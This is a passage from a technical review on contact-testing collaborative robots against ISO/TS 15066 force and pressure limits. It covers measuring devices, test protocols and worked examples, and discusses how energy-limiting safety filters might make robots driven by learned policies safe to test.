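The team pressed the device slowly, at 25 mm a minute, at stiffness settings from 10 to 75 N/mm. The measured stiffness levelled off at about 60 N/mm, below the 75 N/mm that ISO/TS 15066 gives for the hand. The springs can already turn to 80°, where the formula gives 97% of the maximum stiffness. Turning them further would add almost nothing, so the team plans to use stiffer springs.

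A person's fingers struck this device only to test its pressure sensor, not to compare the device's response with that of a hand. The paper gives 10 N/mm as an example setting for the head, whereas BGIA's constant for the forehead is 150 N/mm. By the square-root rule for impact energy, a device set to 10 N/mm would measure only about a quarter of the force measured at 150 N/mm. An adjustable device saves time, but it also makes it easy to choose a setting that dangerously underestimates the force.

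### Which stand-ins have a link to living people?

Two laboratory models have a more direct link to living people. Samarathunga and colleagues describe a hand dummy by Liu and colleagues, who measured how living hands responded to clamping at the centre of the palm, the base of the thumb and the pad of the forefinger, then fitted a model with five elastic and viscous elements to the results. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the stiffness in this model grows with the square of the compression. Doubling the compression therefore multiplies the elastic force by eight, compared with two for an ordinary spring.

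The other model is an artificial forearm with skin, fat, muscle and bone. Its developers put pressure sensors in it to imitate the detection of pain near the surface and deeper down, and compared its output with pain thresholds from human forearms. The model could help explain why the force that causes pain varies with the size of the contact face, because a single load cell cannot distinguish pressure in the skin from pressure in the muscle.

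Behrens and Zimmermann also used data from living people for the common spring devices, choosing the five springs to match curves from volunteers. The match covers only stiffness, and it is very poor at the forehead and shin. Even a good match would not be an independent check, because the springs were chosen to fit the same data. An independent check would apply the same harmless blow to new volunteers and the finished device, then compare the two force curves.

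Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers had tested the more realistic stand-ins mainly in isolated laboratory conditions or simulations. They found no independent studies that tested the new materials under fast impacts from industrial robots. *Assessing Safety in Physical Human–Robot Interaction in Industrial Setting*, a systematic review from 2025, similarly criticises the field for relying too much on simplified models of slow contact and studying short impacts too little.

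Biomechanical research on the human body has also slowed. Hartmann and colleagues found few studies from 2024 onwards and took this as a sign that researchers think pain thresholds have been measured well enough. But the wide disagreement over soft-tissue pressures suggests that more measurements are needed.

### What a passive spring leaves out

A steel spring has nearly the same stiffness at any speed, while soft tissue resists fast compression more strongly. The pad adds some dependence on speed, but not necessarily the same amount as tissue. Samarathunga and colleagues pressed a thick, soft pad at 10 mm a minute and fitted a model in which the pad's stiffness is 38 N/mm under very slow compression and 57 N/mm under very fast compression. The higher value is an extrapolation from a test 1,500 times slower than a robot moving at the reduced speed of 250 mm/s.

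The measuring devices also don't account for muscle tension. A worker gripping a heavy part has a stiffer forearm than the relaxed volunteers in Magdeburg. If tension raised the forearm's stiffness from 21 to 31 N/mm, the same impact energy would produce about a fifth more force. These figures are illustrative, because the studies of measuring devices did not test tense muscles. An integrator could allow for tension by repeating the test with the next harder spring and keeping the same limit.

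Ordinary devices also move along a single line, so they cannot measure the effect of a gripper dragging across the skin. For robots that strap onto a patient, *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* describes a method in which testers fix pig skin to a dummy, apply the forces of normal use and look for damage under a microscope. The method requires fresh skin and special equipment, and pig skin is considerably thicker than human skin. Researchers had developed an artificial skin for abrasion tests, but nobody had yet shown that it starts to wear at the same load as human skin.

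A device's spring returns to its original state after each impact, so it gives consistent readings, but skin and muscle may not recover before the next blow. In the Mainz study, bruises appeared only from the second round of pressing onwards. Three identical readings therefore show that the robot repeats its motion accurately, but not that a person could take three such blows without injury.

In a contact test, only the limit is based on pain, so a more realistic device cannot correct a limit that is too high.

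### Repeatability or realism

There is a good case for keeping the test simple, because changing the limit or the spring can correct a consistent error but not random variation. Suppose a robot presses on a hand with 154 N, 10% above the slow-contact limit. A spring device that always reads 20% too high would show 185 N and fail the robot every time. Now suppose artificial hands read correctly on average, but their readings vary from hand to hand with a standard deviation of 20%. About one in three of these hands would pass the same robot, and repeating the test on that hand would not reveal the mistake.

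Zimmermann and colleagues accept this trade-off. They suggest that a single hard pad may be the best way to get comparable results, and they prefer to avoid materials whose stiffness depends strongly on speed. A company also needs to know that a robot that passed in one laboratory will pass in another, which is harder to guarantee with disposable tissue.

The defence works only while the errors stay on the safe side. They probably do when a blunt gripper traps a hand or forearm, provided the device has the right spring and a light moving plate. The contact lasts long enough for the device to follow it, the device's stiffness is close to the volunteers', and any overshoot makes the test stricter. In this case, more realistic tissue would add cost and variation, and its main benefit would be to let the robot move somewhat faster.

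The case for using a spring device is much weaker for a brief hit on a free hand, because a heavy plate may miss the peak. It fails for sharp tools, since pig skin tore at forces that could pass a force test, and for dragging contacts, which the device does not measure. Better springs would not solve either problem. Integrators should remove or cover sharp edges, and researchers should use more realistic tissue stand-ins to identify the shapes and motions that a spring device must not be used to approve.

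## How a robot installation is tested point by point

ISO/TS 15066 gives no specific guidance on testing, according to Sirris' *Testing pressure and force in collaborative robot applications*. The COVR protocols, which IFA had a major role in producing, provide free step-by-step instructions, as IFA's *Correct evaluation of collaborative robot safety* (2021) explains. The final draft of ISO/PAS 5672, *Test methods for measuring forces and pressures in human-robot contacts* (2023), describes much the same test. If a robot fails and the integrator modifies it, the tester has to repeat every step.

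### Listing the contacts

The integrator starts from the risk assessment and lists every foreseeable contact. DGUV gives typical cases: a worker reaches into the work area by reflex, leans over to watch, clears a fault or grabs a falling part. COVR typically leaves out vandalism and workers who lose consciousness. For each contact, the integrator notes the body part, its limits and the part of the robot or workpiece that would strike it.

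ISO's draft classifies contacts by whether the body part can move away and how quickly the force rises. A slow contact is a "push" if the body part is free and a "pinch" if it is trapped. A fast contact is an "impact" if the body part is free and a "crush" if it is trapped. A push normally needs no test because the person can easily get away. The other three types need testing unless the risk assessment gives a reason to skip them. A body part counts as free only if the nearest fixed object is at least 500 mm away, so a hand 300 mm from a machine frame counts as trapped.

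The list grows quickly because COVR treats every change of tool, workpiece or safety setting as a separate condition. Three contact points, two workpieces and two safety settings make 12 test cases. For free collisions, COVR lets the integrator focus on the most dangerous and most likely cases and note briefly why the others need no test, but its protocol for trapped body parts has no such exemption.

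### Preparing the device and the robot

The tester fits the measuring device with the spring and pad for the body part. For a hand, the spring is 75 N/mm. ISO's draft requires the device to be at least 75% as stiff as the body part in the steep part of the response curve.

COVR requires a support at least 20 times as stiff as the stiffest spring, which is 1,500 N/mm for the hand. At that minimum, the support flexes slightly, which lowers the reading by about 2% according to the square-root rule for impact energy. The device must face the oncoming robot squarely. If the robot could trap a hand against an edge of the bench, the sharpest surface may be on the bench rather than the robot. Under ISO's draft, the tester must measure the pressure at whichever surface curves most tightly.

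The robot has to run as it will in production, with its real tool and workpiece, its final program and its safety functions configured. COVR specifies an hour of warm-up first. The tester also switches off any force or speed limitation that is not safety-rated, because nobody has shown that it works reliably when a person is in the way. If the robot has no safety function that limits the collision energy, the tester has to run it at maximum speed, even if the program never uses that speed.

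### Running the test

The tester moves the arm slowly to the contact point and places the device so that the robot almost touches it. The tester then backs the arm up along its programmed path, far enough for it to reach its normal speed before the collision. COVR recommends a trial run, followed by three measured collisions. If the device does not fit at the contact point, the tester looks for another point on the path with a similar arm posture and speed. If there is none, the integrator slows the robot until a person could easily avoid it.

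Software then filters the force signal and subtracts any offset in the sensor's reading from before the collision. COVR sets the filter's cut-off at 200 Hz, while DGUV and ISO's draft set it at 100 Hz. The lower cut-off flattens very short peaks more, so two testers could report different forces from the same raw signal.

For a trapped body part, the highest force in the first half second must stay within the transient limit, and the highest force after that must stay within the quasi-static limit. For a body part that can move freely, only the first half second counts, and the tester converts the fixed device's reading to allow for recoil. The robot passes if the highest of the three results is within the limits for both force and pressure. COVR suggests measuring force alone first, because a robot that fails on force needs no pressure test.

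Three repeats are enough if the collisions are nearly identical. When Svarny and colleagues drove a UR10e into a device three times at each position and speed, the standard deviation averaged about 1 N and never exceeded 4 N. In *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), by contrast, 60 collisions at 0.4 m/s averaged 98 N with a standard deviation of 44 N. The readings depended on how squarely the robot hit the device and when the stop command took effect. If the readings followed a bell curve, about one in six would exceed the 140 N limit used in the study, but three in a row would stay below it more than half the time. A tester who sees a spread this wide should look for the cause, because three results cannot reliably show the worst case.

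### An example with three contact points

Suppose an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg moves metal brackets from a tray to a fixture. It descends at 250 mm/s and crosses the bench at 600 mm/s. The integrator has found three contacts that need testing. The table shows invented readings, each the highest of three measurements, followed by the limit from ISO/TS 15066.

| Contact | Force in first 0.5 s (N) | Force after 0.5 s (N) | Peak pressure (N/cm²) | Result |
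|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper housing traps a hand on the bench | 203 (limit 280) | 64 (limit 140) | 104 (limit 190) | Pass |
| Corner of the bracket traps a hand on the fixture | 186 (limit 280) | 61 (limit 140) | 431 (limit 190) | Fail |
| Robot's wrist hits a forearm in mid-air | 299 (limit 320) | Not applicable | 82 (limit 360) | Pass |

The wrist readings already include the conversion for recoil. The tester used colour film for the trapped hand, so the lower quasi-static pressure limit applies throughout the contact.

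The bracket produces slightly less force than the housing, but the pressure under its corner is more than twice the limit. That pressure would also exceed the transient limit of 380 N/cm², so an electronic film would not change the result. A tester who measured only force would have approved this contact. DGUV notes that pressure is usually the decisive value when a robot traps a hand or forearm, because tools and workpieces have edges.

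The integrator first slows the descent to 150 mm/s. The force drops to 112 N and the pressure to 270 N/cm², which is still too high. At this point DGUV recommends changing the design, for example with larger surfaces, padding or an elastic gripper. The integrator fits new gripper jaws that enclose the corner, returns to 250 mm/s and measures 150 N/cm², which passes.

The other two contacts also need new tests, because the new jaws change the gripper's shape and add weight. The forearm contact is the main concern, since it was only 21 N below its limit.

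### How force changes across the workspace

Under COVR, testers should choose the point on the robot's path where a collision is most likely, but the force may be much higher elsewhere. To map these differences, Svarny and colleagues lowered a UR10e and a KUKA LBR iiwa onto a measuring device set up to represent a human hand. They took 934 measurements at different speeds, heights and distances from the robot's base. At the same speed, the force varied by more than 100% across the workspace, and it was generally highest near the base and at low heights.

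They then fitted a formula to part of the data. For the UR10e it is

ln F = 6.299 + 3.376v − 1.105d − 1.307d² − 1.526dh − 6.695h² + 4.092d²v − 6.009dv² + 8.521dh²,

where F is the peak force in newtons, v the speed in m/s, d the horizontal distance from the base in metres and h the height in metres. At 0.20 m/s, the formula gives these forces:

| Height above the base | 0.52 m from the base | 0.70 m from the base | 0.89 m from the base |
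|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 m | 398 N | 278 N | 184 N |
| 0.46 m | 200 N | 172 N | 142 N |

The ISO/TS 15066 formula gives 212 N at all six positions because it uses one effective mass for the whole workspace. This is little more than half the fitted force at the nearest, lowest position and about 50% above the fitted force at the farthest, highest one. An integrator who relied on the ISO/TS 15066 formula would allow the UR10e to hit a trapped hand at 0.26 m/s, expecting 280 N. The fitted formula gives about 480 N for that speed at the nearest, lowest position.

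The map can also show where a robot may safely move faster. At 0.8 m from the base and 0.4 m above it, the UR10e could run at 0.16 m/s and the KUKA at 0.20 m/s without exceeding 140 N. The ISO formula permits only 0.13 m/s for the UR10e and 0.16 m/s for the KUKA. Moving a task to a better part of the bench can therefore allow a higher speed without any change to the robot.

Fitting the formula took only 27 combinations of position and speed for each robot. Its predictions for the UR10e were at most 4% too low, and those for the KUKA at most 9% too low. Svarny and colleagues suggest adding 10% to every prediction, which leaves almost no margin for the KUKA. They also found that turning the UR10e's base changed the force by no more than 10 N, so a tester can often measure in one direction and apply the result to all directions around that robot.

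Each map applies to one robot moving downwards and striking with one part of its surface. Svarny and colleagues do not expect the results to carry over to other directions or postures. An integrator can therefore best use a map to find the worst point on a path and choose a sensible starting speed, but still has to run the test.

### Five readings of the same contact

When a robot traps a hand against a table but pulls back within a fraction of a second, the definitions in ISO/TS 15066 do not clearly classify the contact. Kirschner and colleagues identified five ways to assess it, which lead to very different permitted speeds.

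| Assessment | Force limit (N) | Speed for Franka Emika (m/s) | Speed for UR10e (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, with the hand's mass as 0.6 kg | 280 | 1.29 | 1.25 |
| Formula, with the hand immovable | 280 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Formula, with the hand immovable and the robot's mass based on posture | 280 | 0.55 | No data |
| Measurement, as transient contact | 280 | Depends on the test | Depends on the test |
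| Measurement, as quasi-static contact | 140 | Depends on the test | Depends on the test |

The first assessment is dangerous because at 1.29 m/s the force on a trapped hand would be about three times the limit. The choice between the last two can halve the permitted speed. Kirschner and colleagues consider the 140 N limit unnecessarily strict for such a short contact.

COVR settles the question with its half-second rule. Kirschner and colleagues wanted ISO to stop using the same words for the type of contact and the phase of the force. A year later, ISO's draft measurement specification roughly does this by using "crush" for a fast contact with a trapped body part. But ISO's *Industrial robot applications and robot cells* (2025) still lists its limits under "quasi-static and transient contact", so integrators still have to translate between the two sets of terms.

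### What protective skins change

Soft covers can reduce collision force without slowing the robot, but the benefit depends heavily on the robot's settings. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) measured 2,250 collisions with three robots, using AIRSKIN, a commercial cover made of air-filled pads. Pressing on a pad raises the air pressure inside, and a sensor then signals the robot to stop. The team also tested the pads with this signal disconnected, so they worked only as padding.

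The table shows the average change in peak force compared with the same robot without a skin.

| Robot and contact | Padding only | Skin triggers a milder stop | Skin triggers the strictest stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| UR10e, free | −40% | −39% | Not tested |
| UR10e, trapped | −6% | −10% | −56% |
| KUKA iiwa, free | −46% | Not tested | −45% |
| KUKA iiwa, trapped, own sensors trigger an immediate power cut | −32% | −35% | −40% |
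| KUKA iiwa, trapped, own sensors trigger a controlled stop | −26% | −34% | −67% |

In free collisions, the stop signal did not change the peak, probably because the impact was over before the robot could slow down much. But without the signal, the arm continues along its path and may trap the person against something else.

For a trapped body part, the type of stop mattered more than the padding. On the UR10e, the skin could trigger either a safeguard stop or an emergency stop. The robot reacted about equally fast to both, but only the emergency stop greatly reduced the force. However, the arm then stayed pressed against the device instead of bouncing back. The remaining force was below the 140 N limit on the UR10e, but sometimes exceeded it on the KUKA iiwa, even with a pad.

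Svarny and colleagues also extended the ISO speed formula to include the energy that a pad absorbs:

v = √(F²/(kμ) + d_s²k_s/μ).

Here F is the force limit, k the stiffness of the body part, μ the reduced mass, d_s the distance the pad can compress and k_s its stiffness. A pad with a stiffness of 3 N/mm that compresses by 16 mm absorbs about 0.38 J. This raises the UR10e's permitted speed against a trapped hand from 0.26 to 0.35 m/s at 280 N, and from 0.13 to 0.26 m/s at 140 N. The extended formula predicted the measured forces better than the original, but it assumes that the pad compresses fully, so it cannot give a force for slow collisions. It also ignores the stop settings that made a large difference in the tests.

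The third robot was a conventional industrial arm weighing about 255 kg. In free collisions at up to 0.6 m/s, the force stayed below 280 N even without a skin, because the 5.3 kg device could roll away. When the device could not move, the force exceeded 500 N at one position at speeds above 0.30 m/s, even with an active skin. An arm that does well in free collisions therefore still needs the test for a trapped hand.

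### What a pass covers

A pass applies only to the program, tool, payload, speed and safety settings used in the test, and to the contact points and body parts that the tester checked. In ISO's draft, the robot passes "for the target application environment". ANSI, the US standards body, describes a test report that warns against treating a force-limited robot as safe "out of the box". *Pressure and force measurement of machines, robots, and mobile robots* describes a Danish Technological Institute service in which a specialist visits the company and measures the robot together with its tool and workpiece.

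Once the installation passes, COVR recommends backing up the program and locking the controller so that only authorized people can change it. Any change to the program, even a seemingly harmless one, requires a new validation because the safety settings are often part of the program. If the program switches between several safety settings, each one needs its own test.

DGUV also lists new parts, a rebuilt workplace, worn joints or brakes, repairs, accidents and crashes as reasons to check the forces and pressures again. After wear or a repair, a few reference measurements or the robot's internal tests may be enough. DGUV recommends a yearly inspection with at least a visual check and a test of the robot's functions.

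These rules make frequent changes expensive. Kirschner and colleagues needed about half an hour to prepare each contact point and around six trials to find the fastest speed that met the limit. Testing one point for one body part took 52 minutes in total, without measuring pressure. Testing three points for two body parts would take more than five hours, so even a small change could stop production for most of a working day. Kirschner and colleagues concluded that this makes flexible robot workplaces uneconomical. Force maps could reduce the number of trials, but the integrator would still need a fixed program to test and lock, which a learned controller does not provide.

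## Whether contact tests suit robots driven by learned policies

An integrator can lock a fixed program after testing it, and the robot will then repeat the motions that struck the measuring device. Locking a learned policy gives much less assurance that the robot will repeat the tested motions, because the same network produces a different movement when a part lies two centimetres further left or when someone leans into the camera's view.

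### What a pass takes for granted

The inference from a passed contact test to safe operation needs five premises:

1. People can tolerate loads below the limit.
2. The measuring device receives roughly the load that a body part would receive from the same motion.
3. The integrator has listed every contact that matters.
4. In those contacts, the robot has the tool, workpiece, posture and speed that it had in the test.
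5. Anyone who changes the robot's behaviour repeats the test.

The premises about tissue and collision physics still hold for learned policies. A forearm hurts at the same load whether a learned policy or a fixed program controls the robot, and the peak force still depends on speed, effective mass and stiffness. The disputed pressure values for soft tissue and the measuring device's poor match at the forehead are no worse a problem for a learned policy than for a fixed program.

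When a robot runs a learned policy, the first part of a contact test to fail is the list of contacts to measure. A program that moves brackets from a tray to a fixture follows one path, so the integrator can check along it for places where a hand could get trapped. A learned policy that picks brackets out of a bin follows no single path. It may approach one bracket from the left and the next from above, and after a failed grasp it may try again from an angle that appears nowhere in its training data.

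The tool geometry is also uncertain because the gripper holds different objects. A robot clearing a table with a learned policy might pick up a sponge and then a fork, and could hold the fork by either end. The contact area can shrink from several square centimetres to a few square millimetres from one grasp to the next, which makes pressure the stricter limit instead of force.

The effective mass varies too, because the policy determines both the gripper's location and the arm's posture. An arm with seven joints can hold its gripper at the same point with the elbow in many positions.

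Retraining undermines the last premise. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, describe learned controllers that insert and solder cables on an electric-motor production line. They improved the insertion controller with five extra demonstrations totalling 16 seconds of data. If every change to a program requires a new validation, a tester would have had to repeat the validation after this update.

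A learned policy that uses camera images may react to the measuring device, whereas a fixed program would not. The device is a metal box on a bench and looks nothing like a hand. The robot might avoid it, try to pick it up or slow down in front of it, and would then strike it differently from how it would strike a person.

A tester could avoid this problem by recording the policy's motions near people or dummies and replaying the dangerous ones into the device as fixed trajectories. This should reproduce the first force peak well. In the earlier two-mass example, the force on a trapped hand peaks after 18 ms, and a policy that issues a new target 30 times a second would usually not have reacted by then. The replay is a less reliable guide to the squeeze that follows, because the real policy might pull back or push harder to finish its task.

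### How many random contacts would be enough

The tester can draw contacts at random from those the policy produces instead of trying to list them. If a share q of all such contacts stays within the limit, the chance that n independent draws all pass is qⁿ. A robot that kept only 95% of its contacts within the limit would therefore have a 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, chance of passing 59 tests in a row. If all 59 pass, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of such contacts stay within the limit.

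The number of passes needed for other shares is

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(q).

The last column below counts only the half hour that Kirschner and colleagues needed to prepare each contact point.

| Share of contacts within the limit | Passes needed, with no exceedance | Preparation time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 30 |
| 99% | 299 | 150 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 1,500 |

If one draw exceeds the limit, the tester needs 93 contacts instead of 59 to support the 95% claim. Three repeats at one contact point don't count as three draws, because they test the same motion.

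Even a successful result is weak evidence of safety, because a 5% failure rate would still mean about a dozen excessive contacts a year if the robot touched someone once every working day. The calculation also leaves out severity, so a reading 5 N over the limit counts the same as a stab with a fork.

A tester could use how far each reading is from the limit, as well as whether it passes. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, define a safety margin of 1 − F/F_max, so a force of 70 N against a limit of 140 N gives 0.5. They propose that the robot predict a lower bound on this margin before each action, and that developers check in trials how often the real margin falls below the predicted bound. Margins could reduce the number of tests if they followed a known distribution, but the rare, odd motions of a learned policy are the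 most likely to depart from it.

A bigger problem is that the 59 random contacts support a claim only about the distribution they came from. If the company moves the bin, changes the lighting, assigns a left-handed worker or retrains the policy, that distribution changes and the old result may no longer apply.

### Searching for dangerous contacts

A search algorithm can look for the worst contacts directly. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, placed a virtual person in a simulated workplace and rewarded the algorithm when that person got hurt. The person has 36 possible actions, each combining one of six walking motions with one of six upper-body movements. At each step, the software also tries different arm positions to check whether the person could reach the robot, including around or behind a barrier.

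A contact counts as dangerous if the ISO/TS 15066 collision model predicts a force above the limit for that body region. The algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of action sequences and makes more attempts on branches that have led to danger. Each attempt is eight 0.2-second actions. There are about 2.8 trillion possible sequences, but each run was limited to 320 attempts.

Huck and colleagues tested the method on six workplaces, each with a deliberate safety flaw, with ten runs per workplace. The tree search missed the hazard in one of the 60 runs, and a random search missed it in seven. The tree search's advantage is modest, and the random search's success suggests that most of the flaws were fairly easy to find.

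None of the six robots ran a learned policy. The method assumes that the robot always reacts the same way to the same human action, but many learned policies generate their motions from random noise. A search would have to vary that noise along with the person's actions, and the simulation would also need realistic camera images. The force estimate uses the robot's speed regardless of direction, so it can flag a robot that is moving away from the person. Huck and colleagues therefore have a human decide which hazards are realistic.

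Searching and sampling complement each other because sampling estimates how often contacts exceed the limit, while a search can find rare cases that sampling easily misses. A search gives no probability, however, and finding nothing after 320 attempts doesn't prove that no contact exceeds the limit. A tester could replay the worst contacts from a search into a measuring device, which would use the limited testing time much better than measuring random contacts.

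### A fixed limit beneath the policy

The main reply to the sampling problem is that engineers can contact-test a safety limit instead of the policy. They put a safety-rated limit on speed, force or energy between the policy and the motors, and test that limit at its worst case. The robot then stays within the limit whatever the policy outputs. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes combining learned policies with fixed safety layers in this way as the practical approach to deployment.

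The tester can then leave out the policy. A simple test program drives the robot into the device using the most dangerous motion the layer permits, with the highest speed, the heaviest posture and the sharpest allowed tool. COVR's maximum-speed rule for robots without a safety function that limits collision energy follows the same reasoning.

This is a good argument, and it also covers retraining, because a new policy would run under the same limit. But it holds only if the tester has found the worst case and the policy cannot change the limit.

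In *Contact Harness* (2026), a vision-language model, which processes images and text, controls a seven-joint arm. The model's instructions cap its movements at 35 mm/s, but the model can set the soft force limit, which is 10 N by default. Letting the model set this limit may be sensible for delicate work, since different tasks need different forces, but a limit the model can change cannot serve as the safety layer.

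A single speed limit for the whole workspace is simple, but it slows the robot more than necessary in some positions. For a hand trapped by the UR10e, the formula fitted by Svarny and colleagues gives a force of 280 N at about 0.10 m/s low down and close to the base, and at about 0.40 m/s high up and far out. A limit that is safe everywhere would therefore slow the robot to a quarter of the speed it could use at the outer position. Some of these speeds may lie outside the measured range, but they show why researchers prefer to limit energy, which accounts for the arm's changing effective mass.

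### Controllers that limit energy

Compressing a trapped hand with a stiffness of 75 N/mm until the force reaches 280 N takes about 0.52 J. If an energy limit keeps the arm's kinetic energy below that value, and the motors add no energy during the impact, the first force peak stays below 280 N in any posture.

One way to enforce the budget is a control barrier function, a rule that restricts how quickly the robot may approach a limit. If the robot has kinetic energy K and the budget is K_max, the rule is

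dK/dt ≤ γ(K_max − K),

where γ sets how abruptly the rule takes effect. With a budget of 0.5 J, a current energy of 0.4 J and γ = 10 per second, the energy may rise by at most 1 J per second. At 0.5 J it may not rise at all. In each control cycle, the filter looks for the motor torques closest to the requested ones that still obey the rule. It needs only the requested torques, so it can work with any policy.

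Zanella, Roozing and Califano (2026), in *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation*, point out that a limit on total energy slows the robot even when it moves sideways or away from the person. Their filter counts only the energy of motion towards an expected contact:

K_d = ½ m_d v_d².

Here v_d is the speed towards the person and m_d is the effective mass in that direction. When the arm retreats, K_d is zero.

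In tests on a Franka arm with an energy budget of 0.05 J, the gripper reached a top speed of 0.61 m/s without a filter. A limit on total energy reduced this to 0.14 m/s, while the directional limit allowed 0.56 m/s.

The directional filter's safety depends on predicting the contact direction correctly. In the same test, the arm's total energy reached about 1.56 J, 31 times the budget. If all of it went into a trapped hand from an unexpected side, the force would be about 480 N instead of the 87 N that the budget implies. This is an upper estimate, because not all of that energy could go into a single contact. Even so, an integrator who does not know where the worker's hands will be should limit the total energy, as Zanella, Roozing and Califano also recommend when the direction is unknown.

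In a separate contact test with a budget of 0.25 J, the filter lowered the peak force on a soft object from about 13.4 to 10.3 N. The researchers ran one trial with the filter and one without, and estimated the forces from the arm's joint sensors instead of using a measuring device. They also used a conventional controller, so the test is stronger evidence for the filter's physics than for its use with a learned policy.

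After the peak, the robot kept pressing with about 9 N in both trials. Energy limits don't restrict this force, because a robot that stands still has no kinetic energy, however hard its motors squeeze. Protecting a trapped hand therefore requires a separate limit on sustained force.

A different method, the energy tank, doesn't require the robot's effective mass. The controller keeps an account that starts with the permitted energy. It deducts the work that the motors do to speed up the arm, and adds energy back when they brake it. As long as nothing outside pushes the robot,

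kinetic energy + energy in the tank = constant.

When the tank is almost empty, the controller scales down the requested force but keeps its direction, so the arm cannot gain more energy. If a person pushes the robot along, the controller also deducts that energy from the tank and adds damping if the total would exceed the limit. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* reports only simulation tests of this design.

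### Checking each motion in advance

A fixed energy limit slows the robot even when nobody is near. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, developed a filter called SARA shield that applies the limit only when a contact is possible. In every control cycle it goes through the following steps:

1. It plans one short step of the requested motion, followed by a braking motion along the same path.
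2. It calculates all the places that the robot and each part of the person's body could reach in that time, assuming that people move at up to 1.6 m/s.
3. If the two could meet, it checks whether the robot could trap the body part against a table, a wall or another part of the arm.
4. It compares the arm's kinetic energy with the threshold for that body part, tool shape and type of contact.
5. If the motion passes, the robot carries out the step. If it fails, the robot follows the last braking motion that passed.

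The robot always has a verified braking motion available, so it can still stop safely if the policy outputs a bad command. The method suits learned control because it doesn't depend on a fixed path.

Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, and simulated the robot's response to their movements. With a blunt tool, the robot covered 92.6% of the path it would have covered without protection. It covered 38.5% with a constant speed limit of 0.25 m/s, and 6.8% when it stopped for anyone inside a fixed zone.

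Part of this gain is hard to explain. When the team treated every contact as clamping, the figure for the blunt tool fell to 82.3%. But the team used the same blunt-contact thresholds for clamped and free body parts, so the distinction should hardly matter. Some of the difference may come from cases in which the robot could clamp several body parts together, because the filter then uses the lowest of their thresholds.

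The team also drove a real robot arm into a commercial measuring device. They tested four tool shapes with the device set up for each of five body parts, with five impacts each, and no reading exceeded its limit. This is the closest published match to the worst-case test described above. But they entered the position of the simulated body part manually, so the result supports the energy calculation and the braking but doesn't show whether the sensors would have detected a real hand in time.

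To test free collisions, Thumm and colleagues had the arm strike a pendulum and calculated the transferred energy from the height of the swing. All the values stayed below the set limits, but this is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a pendulum often receives only part of the robot's energy. For their lightest pendulum, even a perfectly elastic impact would transfer only about two thirds of it. The arm could therefore have exceeded its energy limit even though the measured values were below it.

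The guarantee also depends on the filter having the person's position with a known maximum error. The experiments used a motion-tracking system for this. It further assumes that people don't move into a painful contact themselves, which no limit on the robot's energy could prevent. For example, if a free hand with ISO's effective mass of 0.6 kg hit a stationary 10 kg robot arm at 1.6 m/s, the two-mass formula would give about 330 N, above the 280 N limit.

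Pagliarani and colleagues list other ways such filters can fail, including hidden body parts, delayed signals and wrong predictions of human motion. If a policy keeps outputting unsafe motions, the filter may also have to intervene abruptly. They recommend building safety into the policy from the start instead of relying on a filter at the boundary.

### Keeping the policy on familiar ground

A filter can make a robot driven by a learned policy safer but unable to do its work. If the filter pushes the arm sideways to avoid a person, the arm may end up in a position that none of the policy's training demonstrations covered, and its next movement is then hard to predict.

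Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, address this with PACS, a filter designed for diffusion policies, which turn random noise into a short series of movements. PACS joins these movements into one smooth path and only slows or stops the arm along it. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so its inputs are the same whether the arm moves slowly or fast.

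The team tested three simulated tasks with a moving object on the table. With PACS set to allow low-energy contact, the robot completed 72% of the tasks on average. With a control barrier function that changed the path, it completed only 4%. A run with the safety function off reached 70%, so the checks themselves had little effect on success. But an ordinary controller with no protection completed 91%, which suggests that the new way of planning the path lowers the success rate. On the hardest task, the success rate was 38% with PACS and 74% with the ordinary controller.

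These figures count finished tasks and don't show how hard the robot hit anything. They still matter for safety because an operator whose robot keeps failing has a strong reason to switch the filter off.

### Sharp objects, clamping and intended touch

The worst case depends on what the robot holds, and sharp objects are the largest gap in the argument for a fixed limit. According to Thumm and colleagues, no ISO standard sets force limits for sharp contact. For the hand, SARA shield uses these energy thresholds:

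| Shape | Clamped hand (J) | Free hand (J) |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Wedge | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| Edge | 0.02 | 0.375 |
| Sheet | 0.11 | 0.9 |

A 10 kg arm may approach a clamped hand at 0.31 m/s with a blunt tool but at only 0.06 m/s with an edge. The safety layer must therefore set the speed limit according to what the gripper is holding. If a learned image classifier identifies the object, the limit again depends on a network. Treating every unknown object as an edge would be more cautious, but it would make the robot very slow near a bench.

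The thresholds for a free hand are questionable because they let the robot move towards the hand with four times as much energy when it carries a wedge as when it has a smooth gripper. The mismatch arises because the blunt values come from ISO's limits, while the sharp ones come from experiments that tested animal tissue for skin injuries. Until someone measures both on the same scale, an integrator should use the lower of the two.

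Katranis, Plahl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach*, take a simpler approach that has the same gap. While the robot runs, they calculate a hazard score from the robot's speed, its distance to the person and the direction of the person's head. The score is zero below a minimum speed, typically 250 mm/s, but Thumm and colleagues warn that even a light robot with a sharp tool can injure someone at that speed.

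The soldering robot shows how easily this problem can arise. Kim and colleagues ran two arms without a fence for over five hours, producing 108 motors. A neural network monitored the surroundings, slowed the arms to 70% of their normal speed when someone came near and stopped them when someone reached into the work area. The researchers calculated the arms' maximum energies in slow mode as 0.295 J and 0.167 J, and compared these with the 0.49 J threshold for a blunt impact on a free hand.

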